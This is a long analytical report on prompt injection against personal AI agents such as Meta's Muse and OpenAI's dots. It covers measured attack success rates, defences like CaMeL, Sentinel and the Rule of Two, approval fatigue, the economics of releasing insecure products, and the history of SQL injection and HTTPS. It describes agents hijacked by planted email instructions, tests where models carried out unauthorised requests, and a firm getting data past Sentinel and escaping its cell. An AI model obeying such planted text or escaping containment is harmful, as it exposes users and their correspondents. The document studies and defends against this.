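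Real attempts are not independent, so the formula overstates a single determined attacker's chance of success. In Gray Swan's tests of Opus 4.5, the success rate was 4.7% for one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others resist almost every attack, so further attempts on the resistant ones achieve little.

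A mass attack needs only one attempt per person. If each of Muse's estimated 2.5 million daily users had an agent that faced one attack with a 1% chance of success, the attacker would hijack about 25,000 agents on average. Opus 5's 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts would be about 0.13% per attempt if the attempts were independent. Even at that rate, the attacker would hijack about 3,400 agents.

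These averages don't require independence, but the actual number could be far from them. Users of one product share one model, so an email that fools one agent may fool a large share of the rest. A criminal can open an account, test emails on it until one works, and send only that one to everyone else. The success rate could then be far above the average in a test. But a maker that notices the attack can block the email for all its users at once, while the maker of a program that runs on people's own computers usually can't act so quickly.

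### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

In its March 2026 post, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will succeed in deceiving the worker, so the employer caps refunds and flags suspicious messages to limit the damage.

OpenAI applies this idea to leaks with a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from a conversation that would reach a third party, for example inside a web address. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. This addresses leaks in which an agent loads an image from an address that contains a secret. It would do less against harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as deleting files.

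Another approach is to remove one part of the lethal trifecta. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent browses without access to the user's accounts. Meta has proposed a more general rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", for use until researchers can make models reliably resist prompt injection. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision.

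Personal agents that handle mail, including Meta's own Muse, have all three. An agent that compares prices without logging in anywhere can follow the rule, but Meta has to rely on supervision for most of the tasks it advertises for Muse.

### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, first published in 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that separates the plan for a task from the untrusted text the agent reads while carrying it out. If a user writes, "Send my accountant the form she asked for in her last email," CaMeL keeps the plan for finding and sending the form separate from the text of the email.

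1. A planning model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program finds the accountant's last email, extracts the name of the form, fetches that file and sends it to the accountant's address from the user's contacts.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. The planning model never reads the email.
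3. When the program needs the name of the form, the interpreter passes the email to another model. This one can read untrusted text but has no tools. It can only return a value, in this case a name.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. If the rules don't allow this file to go to this recipient, it blocks the call or asks the user.

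If the accountant's email contains a planted instruction to send bank statements to a stranger, it may well mislead the model that reads it. But that model can't send anything, and the program has no step that sends anything to a stranger. The Frontier Model Forum calls CaMeL's guarantees deterministic because they don't depend on any model recognising the attack.

The attacker can still influence the values. The email could make the reading model return the wrong document's name, and the program would then fetch that document. Whether the accountant receives it depends on the security rules, which somebody has to write. CaMeL also can't guarantee that a summary is true, because a false summary involves no forbidden step.

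On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes mail, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Losing about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do seems a reasonable trade-off when an agent handles bank accounts.

The loss may be greater in everyday use. CaMeL works best when the user's request determines the steps in advance, but people also want to make requests like "deal with whatever is in my inbox". The right steps then depend on the emails' contents, which the planning model never receives.

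A newer test suggests that outside permission checks work well, but not perfectly. *Where the check lives* (Foma, 2026) describes CapScope, a system from Peking University. With a conventional list of forbidden actions, 46 of 75 injected attacks got through, compared with 3 of 75 when software outside the model's prompt issued specific permissions. The average time rose from 145 to 316 seconds, which matters less when an agent works in the background than when a user is waiting. Seventy-five attacks are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

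### How Muse and Dots contain an agent

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that attacks will sometimes succeed. Sheasha (2026) writes in Meta's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Meta's bug bounty offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

Each user's virtual machine has an isolated cell, with its own file system, that holds the agent, the tools it runs and the user's working files. Even full administrator rights inside the cell give the agent no such rights over the rest of the machine. More sensitive data and the security services, including classifiers that inspect the model's inputs and outputs, stay outside the cell.

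The agent never sees the user's real passwords and works with surrogate tokens instead (Mathrubhumi, 2026), so an attacker who hijacks it can't simply make it reveal a password for later use. But the agent can still act in the accounts the user has connected, which is enough for many attacks.

Everything the agent tries to send out has to pass through Sentinel, a checkpoint that Meta (2026) says is separate from Muse at the system level. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval. SiliconANGLE adds that Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorises the action and requests the user's approval if it finds none. Users can grant read access without write access, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period.

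Sentinel would probably have stopped many of the simpler thefts that researchers demonstrated on earlier products. One of its two weaknesses is that, like any deterministic control, it relies on code that can have bugs. The security firm NebuSec got data past it and broke out of the cell, as the previous section described.

The other weakness is that even a perfectly coded permission check can't stop harm that falls within the permissions. If a user has allowed Muse to answer messages from buyers, a dishonest buyer may be able to get it to reveal when the user will be away from home. In the 2025 attack on Perplexity's Comet, the agent leaked a login code by replying to a comment on Reddit, the site the user was already reading. A rule that let the agent post on Reddit would have allowed that reply unless something also checked its contents. Narrower permissions reduce this risk, but the agent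 then has to ask the user more questions.

OpenAI's dots have a broadly similar design. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says each dot has its own computer and works only across the apps its user connects. Users define what a dot may do on its own and can add Custom Rules. A separate check runs before a dot acts. In *Introducing dots*, OpenAI also promises action reviews and approvals.

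Running each user's dot on a separate computer keeps a hijacked dot away from other users' files, but not from the accounts its own user has connected. A separate check helps most if it uses information the dot lacks or a rule the dot can't change. If the check is another model reading the same deceptive email, it may make the same mistake as the dot.

### Approval fatigue

When software can't tell whether an action is legitimate, the usual answer is to ask the user. TechRepublic's article recommends mandatory human approval for payments, credential use, data exports and destructive operations. Approval can work well when requests are rare and clear. A person who sees "Pay $900 to a company you have never used?" will probably stop.

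When an agent asks permission for everything, its user gets used to approving requests without reading them, because almost all are legitimate and skipping the reading saves time. If an agent asks 20 questions a day and one in 5,000 comes from an attack, the user would approve requests for about eight months, on average, before meeting a malicious one. Few people would still be reading the requests carefully by then.

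Meta's executives told Axios that asking about every small action can make people approve by reflex. The Frontier ModelForum warns that prompts users click through can create an "illusion of oversight". Neither gives a figure for how often people approve a harmful request. That rate matters because Sentinel and Safe Url both pass uncertain cases to the user.

Even a careful user can approve a harmful action. For example, an agent might read a forged email giving a new address for the user's accountant, then ask whether to send a form there. The request describes the action accurately, but the reason for it is false. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a UT Austin course presentation, lists as a misunderstanding the belief that showing the user a permission prompt prevents harm.

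Makers can reduce approval requests by letting the agent take any action the user can undo, such as drafting a reply or sorting mail into folders, and having it ask only before something leaves the user's control. Fewer requests make each one more noticeable. The maker has to know which actions can be undone, and copying private information to a stranger is never one of them.

### Can anyone solve it completely?

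In December 2025, while describing its work on the Atlas browser, OpenAI said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams on the web. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion that month, based on how language models process text. Both judgements came before Opus 5's results, and better models may have made them outdated.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument is meant to hold however good the model becomes. They divide what an agent observes in a situation $w$ into verified evidence $z(w)$ and unverified claims $u(w)$:

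$$O(w) = (z(w), u(w))$$

An agent that handles refunds could face two situations. In $w_1$ the department head has approved a refund, and in $w_2$ an attacker has invented the approval. If the agent has no way to check, its observations are the same in both, $O(w_1) = O(w_2)$. It can act only on what it observes, so it pays the refund with the same probability $p$ in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability $p$ and wrongly refuses the real request with probability $1-p$. These error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

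The proof is sound, and greater intelligence doesn't help an agent that lacks the necessary information. But the proof doesn't show how often agents face pairs of situations they can't tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say this depends on what the agent can verify. An agent that looks up the approval in the company's records, or asks the user, can then tell the two situations apart. However, they argue that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of situations, while each method of checking covers only some of them. This supports their claim that no agent can be both perfectly safe and perfectly helpful, but it doesn't show that the remaining errors must be common or serious.

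The two kinds of error also differ in cost. Suppose a share $q$ of identical-looking requests are attacks, acting on an attack loses $L$, and acting on a real request is worth $B$. Acting is worthwhile on average only if

$$qL < (1-q)B$$

If a mistake would cost $1,000 and the convenience is worth $1, the agent should refuse or ask whenever more than about one such request in a thousand is an attack. It can sort newsletters without asking, because a mistake there does almost no harm. A well-designed agent can therefore be cautious only where mistakes would do serious harm. Some of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own results support this. They gave agents emails that combined a request the user had authorised with one the user had not. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated explicitly that messages to outsiders needed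 approval, both rates fell to zero, though GPT-5.2's fell only from 65% to 12%. The test had no deliberate attacker, so it is stronger evidence that clear limits prevent mistakes than that they prevent hijacking.

There is therefore a strong case that design can make the risk tolerable for narrow tasks. An agent that only summarises mail doesn't need to send it, so users lose nothing if developers remove that ability. A shopping agent can have a spending limit and a list of approved shops. Developers can make these products reasonably safe without solving prompt injection, although a summary could still be false or a purchase a poor one.

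The case is much weaker for a general agent with standing permission to read, write and spend across a person's accounts. Its expected losses depend on how many attacks it meets, how many succeed and how much damage each success does. Public measurements exist only for the success rate, and they come from tests. The Singapore Consensus, a July statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), still lists defences against prompt injection among the work that needs doing. Meta and OpenAI nevertheless sell general agents whose controls depend on users setting narrow permissions and reading the approval requests.

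## Why do companies release agents before they are secure, and why do people use them?

A company can profit from an agent it knows to be insecure if most of the losses fall on other people. Economists call these losses to others externalities. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. On this view, security problems are likely when the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), concluded that externalities can make it rational for private firms to spend less on security than would be best for society.

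### Why being early pays

Software markets often reward the first company to release a product. A product becomes more valuable as more people use it, partly because other companies then build things that work with it. The first copy may cost millions to produce, while each further copy costs almost nothing. Customers who have stored their data in a product and grown used to it also find it hard to switch. Anderson argues that these conditions tend to leave one firm with most of the market, and that they explain the attitude "we’ll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", which critics blamed on Bill Gates's character. Anderson considers this attitude perfectly rational in many such markets.

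Security can also put off the outside developers a young product needs. Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little security, according to Anderson, because strict controls would have made applications harder to write. Users lost time and had to pay for support, but attracting developers mattered more to Microsoft.

Agents fit only part of this account. An agent that has learned a person's preferences and has permission to use their mail and shopping accounts is tedious to replace, so customers probably get locked in. Customers benefit less from an agent having many other users, because it can sort one person's mail even if nobody else has one. The maker also has to pay for the computing power each task uses, so the cost of an extra user isn't close to zero.

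Companies may still rush to release agents if they expect only one company to win the market. OpenAI introduced its Dots three weeks after Meta launched Muse. Meta's shares rose nearly 25% between Muse's launch and September 24, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Other news may have moved the price too, but a rise that large gives executives a strong reason not to delay a release.

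### A simple model of early release

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that releasing an agent now, instead of after another year of security work, gains its maker $10 per user. Suppose it also causes expected harm of $25 per user, for example through a 1% chance of a $2,500 loss. The maker bears a share $s$ of that harm, through compensation, fines and lost customers. Early release pays the maker whenever

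$$25s < 10$$

If early release earns a maker $10 per user but causes $25 in harm, a maker that bears 10% of the harm loses only $2.50, so it releases. Users and third parties bear the other $22.50. The maker would wait only if it bore more than 40% of the harm. Competition can raise this threshold. If waiting would send customers to a rival, making early release worth $20 per user, the maker would wait only if it bore more than 80%.

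Releasing early can still benefit society overall, because users gain too. If an extra year with the agent is worth $5 to each user beyond what they pay for it, the total gain, including the maker's $10, is $15 and the harm is $25. A maker that bears 10% of the harm releases anyway, and society loses $10 per user. If the year is worth $30 to each user, the total gain is $40 and early release is worthwhile. But a maker that bears half the harm would wait, because it would pay $12.50 and collect $10. Making companies pay for more of the harm can therefore delay useful products, unless the companies can also charge for more of the benefit.

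### Selling first and fixing later

The model so far leaves out repairs. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses how early to release a product with bugs and how much to invest in fixing them afterwards. It assumes that producing or repairing another copy of a program costs effectively nothing, so developing a patch is a fixed cost that the firm can spread over all its customers. A larger market therefore gives the firm a stronger incentive to release a buggier product early and patch it later. Market size has no such effect on quality in the paper's model of physical goods.

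They also found that patching and early release reinforce each other. A firm that invests more in patching can enter the market sooner. When two firms compete, the one that offers customers more value always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get it sooner and receive better support.

The version published in 2006, *Research Note—Sell First, Fix Later*, finds that a software monopolist releases a product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because a monopolist's high price keeps the market small, which weakens the case for releasing early. The model therefore does not support the idea that every early, buggy release is a market failure.

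Repair can be added to the illustration. Suppose a patch costs $F$ to develop, reaches $N$ users and prevents a share $r$ of the harm. Release followed by repair pays the maker whenever

$$25s(1-r) + \frac{F}{N} < 10$$

With a patch that costs $5 million, the thresholds are:

| Share of harm the patch prevents | Users | Patch cost per user | Maker releases early if it bears less than |
|---|---|---|---|
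| No patch | Any number | None | 40% |
| 20% | 10 million | $0.50 | 47.5% |
| 60% | 1 million | $5.00 | 50% |
| 60% | 10 million | $0.50 | 95% |

When repairs are cheap and effective and the market is large, early release is attractive even to a maker that bears nearly all the remaining harm. Much of this is good for everyone, since the patch prevents harm. But the maker has a reason to develop the patch only if it saves the maker more than it costs. With 10 million users, a patch that prevents 60% of the harm costs the maker 50 cents per user and saves it $15 per user multiplied by the share of the harm it bears. A maker that bears less than about 3% of the harm would therefore release early and never repair.

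The ordinary software flaws in Muse resemble the bottom row, because Meta could fix each one centrally. Prompt injection is closer to the 20% row, because training and filters reduce it but don't eliminate it. A patch also can't recover a tax return that someone has already copied, so $r$ depends on both how soon the patch arrives and how well it works.

Mark Zuckerberg also said Meta would later offer "an even higher standard of security for those who want it", under which even Meta could not read the information in a person's agent, ABC News reports. That would protect users from Meta and from anyone who broke into its systems. It would do little against a malicious email, because the agent would still have to read the user's information to work.

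### Buyers who can't see security

If users could judge how safe an agent was, makers of insecure agents would lose customers or have to charge less. They would then bear much of the cost of harm to their users, even without a law requiring it. Akerlof (1970) explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* how this market pressure can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do.

Akerlof's example is the used-car market. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Any sale could benefit both sides, but buyers can't tell the cars apart. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars among these won't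 sell either, and buyers value the rest at about $560 on average. At every price, buyers value the cars on offer at less than that price, so no cars are sold.

Anderson applied this to security products, where bad ones tended to drive out good ones even in fairly competitive markets. The same pressure probably affects agents. If one maker spends $5 per user on stronger containment and another spends it on a more natural voice, every user can hear the voice but hardly anyone can inspect the containment.

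Unlike used-car sellers, the makers of agents don't fully know the quality of what they sell. The market has also grown very fast despite the uncertainty, so uncertainty is more likely to weaken the pressure for security than to stop trade. Makers can also try to prove their agents' quality, as Anthropic does by publishing attack success rates, including unflattering ones.

Buyers need some reason to believe such evidence. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, vendors paid for their own evaluations. Anderson writes that this gave them a motive to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. He was involved in about half a dozen disputed cases, and none had a satisfactory outcome. Agent makers likewise choose many of the tests whose results they publish. The results may be accurate, but a cautious buyer can't easily compare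 them when companies choose different tests.

Better information for users would not remove the harm to people who never chose the product. A user's mailbox contains messages from friends, doctors and clients, and their secrets leak along with the user's. *Information Security Economics* recounts that in 2000 Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution, because someone who connects one to the internet, like someone who burns coal, doesn't bear all the harm that results. They proposed tradable credits for vulnerabilities, like those for carbon. Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley, made a similar point about attacks that used thousands of hijacked home computers to overload a website. As Anderson reports it, people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers attacking Amazon.

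### When protection depends on several people

A user's safety depends on the agent's maker, the user, and often the authors of add-on software. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out how much effort each party would make if it considered only its own interests. With two parties whose efforts add together, the first one's payoff is

$$v_1P(x_1+x_2)-c_1x_1$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two parties' efforts, $P$ is the probability that the system works, $v_1$ is the value of a working system to the first party, and $c_1$ is that party's cost per unit of effort. The first party stops when more effort would cost it more than it would gain, ignoring the benefit to the other party. Total effort therefore always falls short of what would be best for the two together. In this model, only the party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost makes any effort.

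The user can end up doing the security work even when the maker could do it for less. Suppose again that the maker bears $2.50 of the harm and the user $22.50, and that a unit of effort costs the maker $1 and the user $5. The ratio of harm borne to cost of effort is 4.5 for the user and 2.5 for the maker. The user therefore makes all the effort, though the maker could do it for a fifth of the cost. This example exaggerates, because real makers do spend money on security and a user's vigilance can't fully replace it. But an agent that asks its user to check 20 permission requests a day puts the work on the user in a similar way.

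When the parties' efforts add together, Varian would make the party that can prevent failure most cheaply pay for everyone else's losses. In the release model, that would raise $s$ to 100%.

Some systems are only as safe as their least careful contributor. Varian found that such systems become less reliable as the number of contributors grows, if effort is harder for some than for others. A person who installs 20 OpenClaw skills, each by a different author, has this problem, because one malicious skill is enough to compromise the agent.

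### How much security is worth buying

Even a company that bore every loss would not try to remove every risk. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Without extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability $v$. After the firm spends $z$, it succeeds with probability $S(z,v)$. If $L$ is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks, the net benefit of the spending is

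$$[v-S(z,v)]L-z$$

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar improves security by less than the one before. The firm should therefore stop spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. For two broad families of the function $S$, they proved that the best amount to spend is always below $1/e$, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing.

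In one of their examples, a firm expects to lose $400,000 from a breach if it spends nothing on security, and the best amount to spend is $100,000. By their formula, this halves the chance of a breach, so the firm still expects to lose $200,000. Spending another $100,000 would reduce that loss by only about $67,000, so the firm is right to accept the remaining risk even though it could afford to reduce it.

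The 37% figure is not a safe upper limit for a security budget. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that satisfy all the original assumptions and justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical condition on the smoothness of $S$, Willemson could push the figure as close to 100% as desired. Some risk is still worth accepting, because a firm should never spend more than it expects to save.

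Gordon and Loeb also leave out catastrophic losses, consider a single period with no advantage to being first, and count only the firm's own losses. If the firm in their example bears only 10% of the $400,000 loss, its first dollar of security spending saves it about 40 cents, so its best budget is zero. Spending on security is worthwhile only if the firm bears more than a quarter of the loss. An agent maker could therefore follow the model correctly, spend nothing on security, and leave its customers with $360,000 of expected losses.

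### Why people use agents they distrust

In a survey of 1,500 US consumers, 8% said they would trust Meta with their passwords. Muse's ten million downloads don't necessarily contradict this, because 8% of American adults is more than 20 million people, about twice as many as had downloaded Muse in the United States by late October. The people who installed it may be the ones who trust Meta, and others may have tried it without connecting anything important. Some surely distrust Meta and use Muse anyway, but it's impossible to tell how many from these two figures.

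People who understand the danger also find agents appealing. In *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News that it would be lovely to have an assistant that reads email, orders goods and pays bills. But Kovetz does not trust any agent on sale with that access, and thinks leading companies rushed them to market without enough security.

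The benefits of an agent are easier for users to see than the risks. ABC News found users who said Muse had cancelled forgotten subscriptions, negotiated a lower internet bill and dealt with parking tickets. People chose to post these stories, so they are weak evidence about the average user, but each describes a saving the user could check. The risk is harder to notice. If 1% of users suffer a serious hijacking each year, 99 in 100 will have a trouble-free year, and if the risk stays the same, about 95 in 100 will have five trouble-free years in a row. These users cannot tell from their own experience whether their agent is risky or perfectly safe.

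The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks companies are making this mistake as well. In his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (discussed in Willison, 2025), he argues that companies let unreliable model output trigger serious actions and drop human oversight because "it worked last time". He says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". The title phrase comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan and describes how an organisation ignores a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and ignoring the rule becomes part of its culture. People have partly blamed this process for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

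Rehberger's essay argues by analogy and does not measure how often companies relax their controls. It does describe a temptation that comes with using agents, since turning off approval requests saves time immediately and usually does no visible harm. Using an agent without incident is still some evidence that it is safe, provided someone would notice a hijacking.

### The case for releasing early

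One argument for early release is that delay withholds benefits from users. If an agent saves people money or hours on the telephone, waiting a year deprives everyone of that, including the great majority whom no criminal would have attacked. A disabled user who can't easily fill in forms may lose far more than the average user. Meanwhile, very few losses from insecure agents have been documented.

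A year of extra testing may also improve safety less than it appears to. Anderson imagines a large product with a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug in that time. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from the other figures. The corrected numbers make the defender's position worse.) Nobody could make such a product safe by testing it. One solution Anderson offers is to make the security-critical part small enough for engineers to find its bugs, which the maker has to do when designing the product.

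Companies also learn things from real use that they can't learn in a laboratory. Outside researchers such as Wardle can examine a released product, and users ask for things no tester thought of. Users' complaints, such as the Toronto keyboard seller's, show when agents interpret permissions too broadly.

This is a good argument for releasing an agent to some people, but a much weaker one for releasing it to ten million in forty days. Anthropic first offered its browser agent to 1,000 subscribers, which was enough to learn from and limited how many people it could harm. The ten-millionth user teaches the maker almost nothing but gives criminals another mailbox to attack. A fast launch makes more sense as a way to win the market than as a way to learn.

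### What would separate a fair risk from a shifted cost

The low number of known losses can't show whether early release is efficient, because most losses would be hard to trace to an agent. Agent makers could publish how many accounts attackers had hijacked per million users, how much those users lost, and how much the company repaid. If losses came to 50 cents per user and benefits to $100, early release would look efficient even if the makers repaid nothing, though the victims could still object that it was unfair. If losses were $25 per user and makers repaid $2.50, users would have to benefit a lot to justify the release, and the makers would have little reason to check whether they did.

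A company that released an agent early and promised to reimburse hijacked users in full would show that it expected the harm to be smaller than its own gain. That promise would be stronger evidence than any statement about safety. Refusing to promise this would prove less, because a company may also fear false claims or losses too large to predict.

An experiment could test whether users knowingly accept the risk. A company could tell a random group of customers the measured chance that their agent will be hijacked, then offer all customers a version with narrower permissions. If the informed group chose the narrower version no more often than the others, ignorance would not be the main reason people use risky agents. The experiment would not cover the friends and clients whose messages are in a user's mailbox, so researchers would have to count their losses separately.

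The most direct test of cost-shifting is to see how a company responds when its share of the losses changes. If it added protections or delayed a launch only where a new rule made it pay, it had probably been rushing because others were paying. If it changed nothing, either the harm was small or launching first was worth more than the losses it had to cover.

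## How did the early web become safer?

Two security flaws of the early web lasted for many years after programmers knew how to fix them. One was SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name. The other was unencrypted browsing, which let anyone on the same network read what a visitor and a website sent each other. Encryption now protects nearly all browsing, but software companies still sell products with SQL injection flaws, partly because a browser can detect an unencrypted connection and warn the visitor but can't check how a site builds its database commands.

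### How SQL injection works

Most websites keep their data in a database and fetch it with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a telephone company's site lets visitors type in a number to find out whose it is. In simplified English rather than real SQL, the programmer writes a command with a gap in it:

> FIND the name WHERE the number is [what the visitor typed]

The site's program fills the gap and sends the whole line to the database. This works as long as visitors type only numbers. But a visitor could type a number followed by "THEN LIST all customers". The database would then receive two commands in one line and run both, because nothing in the line shows that a stranger wrote the second.

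The first public description of SQL injection appeared on December 25, 1998 in *Phrack*, a magazine for hackers. In *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, rain.forest.puppy (1998) wrote that a colleague had already told Microsoft that its database accepted several commands in one line, and Microsoft had answered that this was not a problem. The database was indeed working as designed, and the mistake was in the websites' code, but Microsoft's answer left the programmers of every website to discover the mistake for themselves.

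The article recommended cleaning up visitors' input, for example by checking that a number contained only digits. It also showed how easily this can fail. One Microsoft tool automatically altered quotation marks in a visitor's text so that the text couldn't close the quotation marks around it in the command. But numbers in SQL don't have quotation marks around them, so this didn't protect fields that expected a number.

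The article's preferred remedy was to pass the visitor's text as a parameter. A parameterised query does this in two steps:

1. The program sends the command with the gap still in it. The database works out what the command will do and where the missing value belongs.
2. The program sends the visitor's text as the value. The database only compares it with the stored numbers. If the text contains an extra command, the database looks for a customer whose number is that entire text, and finds nobody.

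This works however cunning the visitor's text is, because the database has settled what it will do before the text arrives.

### Why the flaw outlived its remedy

Parameterised queries were thus available to at least some programmers in 1998. MySQL, a widely used free database, added them in June 2004. Nearly twenty years later, CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) still described SQL injection as a persistent defect in commercial software. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.)

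Old code was one obstacle, because a new database feature protects only the programs that use it. Somebody has to find and rewrite each unsafe command in older programs. Even if programmers get 99.9% of a program's 1,000 commands right, one remains unsafe, and that may be enough for an attacker to get in.

Many programmers also didn't know about the flaw. In *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, an early paper for the Black Hat security conference, Litchfield blamed its frequency on "a lack of understanding, or even a complete ignorance" of the problem. A page whose code joins two pieces of text works perfectly in ordinary use, so the programmer sees no sign of the mistake.

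Ignorance is a poor excuse for established software companies, especially after 2004, so the weak penalty probably mattered more for them. CISA and the FBI write that decisions not to build in security mostly harm customers, the economy and national security. An editor's note in *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), from the security-training company SANS, calls SQL injection the "least necessary" vulnerability and concludes that "Ship Fast" will always beat "Secure by Design". Card-industry rules and breach-notice laws made some breaches expensive, but mostly for the company that lost the data, which often hadn't written the software.

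SQL injection had caused large losses long before the 2024 alert, but those losses did not end the problem. In 2009 US prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez with using it to help steal more than 130 million card numbers from the payment processor Heartland and other companies.

In 2023, more than 24 years after the *Phrack* article, the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to break into MOVEit, a program from Progress Software that organisations use to transfer files. Progress issued patches for three critical flaws between May 31 and June 15, but Cl0p had already stolen data. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). Most of those people had probably not chosen MOVEit or even heard of it.

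The alert that followed in March 2024 urged executives to have their code reviewed and told customers to ask vendors whether they had done such a review, but it required nothing. Its most useful advice was to give programmers tools that use the safe method by default, and to check new code automatically before it enters a product. It called cleaning up the input "brittle" and often easy to bypass.

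### What the OWASP lists measure

OWASP, a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. Injection, which covers SQL injection and similar flaws, ranked sixth on the first list in 2003, according to Security Innovation's *What’s Old with the OWASP Top 10*. It ranked first from 2010 until 2021, according to The Record's *OWASP Top 10 ranking has a new leader after ten years*, and then dropped to third. OWASP (2025) ranks it fifth.

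These ranks are a rough guide to progress, because a flaw can fall down the list when others become more common, and OWASP has changed its categories several times. In 2021 it broadened Injection to include cross-site scripting, in which text that one person leaves on a web page runs as a program in another visitor's browser. Injection still fell to third place, which makes a real decline more likely.

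The 2025 list draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP describes cross-site scripting as frequent but low-impact, and SQL injection as infrequent but high-impact. Yet Injection still has more publicly recorded vulnerabilities than any other category on the list. SQL injection has probably become rare in a typical application, but not across all the software in use.

Safer tools probably caused most of the decline. Many web frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for sites, now write parameterised queries automatically, so a programmer can avoid the flaw without having heard of it. Their effect is hard to separate from that of better training and testing. Public embarrassment looks like a weaker explanation, because each breach embarrassed one company while thousands of others had the same flaw.

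### Encrypting the password and nothing else

The web had a remedy for eavesdropping almost from the start. In 1994 Netscape, which made an early web browser, introduced HTTPS, a secure version of HTTP, the web's basic method of communication. HTTPS encrypted the connection with a system called SSL. It also used certificates, digital documents in which a company trusted by browsers vouches that a server belongs to the address the visitor typed.

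Most site owners used HTTPS only for payments and passwords. After a user logs in, the site gives the browser a "cookie", a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request to identify the user. Many sites encrypted the password but not the cookie, so anyone on the same café Wi-Fi could copy the cookie and use the account without knowing the password. Walder (2010), in *Like Lambs To The Slaughter*, dates papers on this attack to 2004 and names several programs that could already carry it out.

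On October 24, 2010, Eric Butler, a programmer in Seattle, released Firesheep, an add-on for the Firefox browser that made the attack almost effortless. It listed the names and photographs of people nearby who were using vulnerable sites, and double-clicking a name opened that person's account. Butler (2010) wrote in *Firesheep* that websites had ignored their responsibility to users for too long, and he wanted the tool to make people demand better.

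People downloaded Firesheep more than 339,000 times within days, according to eWeek's *New Twitter Session Hijacking Tool Follows Firesheep*, and 919,997 times by early December. News headlines often warned people about open Wi-Fi instead of blaming the sites. Butler and Gallagher (2010) said in their December talk, *Firesheep*, that insecure Wi-Fi was not the problem and that session hijacking was "still a huge problem".

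Firesheep may have pushed some of the sites it exposed to adopt encryption sooner, but it didn't change the web as a whole. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), a study of traffic on one network, found that unencrypted connections still carried more than 90% of downloaded data in 2013. By 2016 that share had fallen to about 55%, but about 85% of the encrypted data came from just 20 domains. YouTube's move to HTTPS in 2014 accounted for part of the change. Embarrassment and public concern seem to work best on a few famous companies, since owners of small sites had little reason to expect press attention.

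### Making certificates free

Encryption was expensive and awkward for small sites. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate, according to *Let's Encrypt* by Aas, Barnes and colleagues. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and had to repeat the work each year. About 20% of certificates expired without renewal. A 2013 study cited in the paper found that only 45% of certificates on servers were correctly configured, and about 13% were so badly configured that some visitors couldn't open the site.

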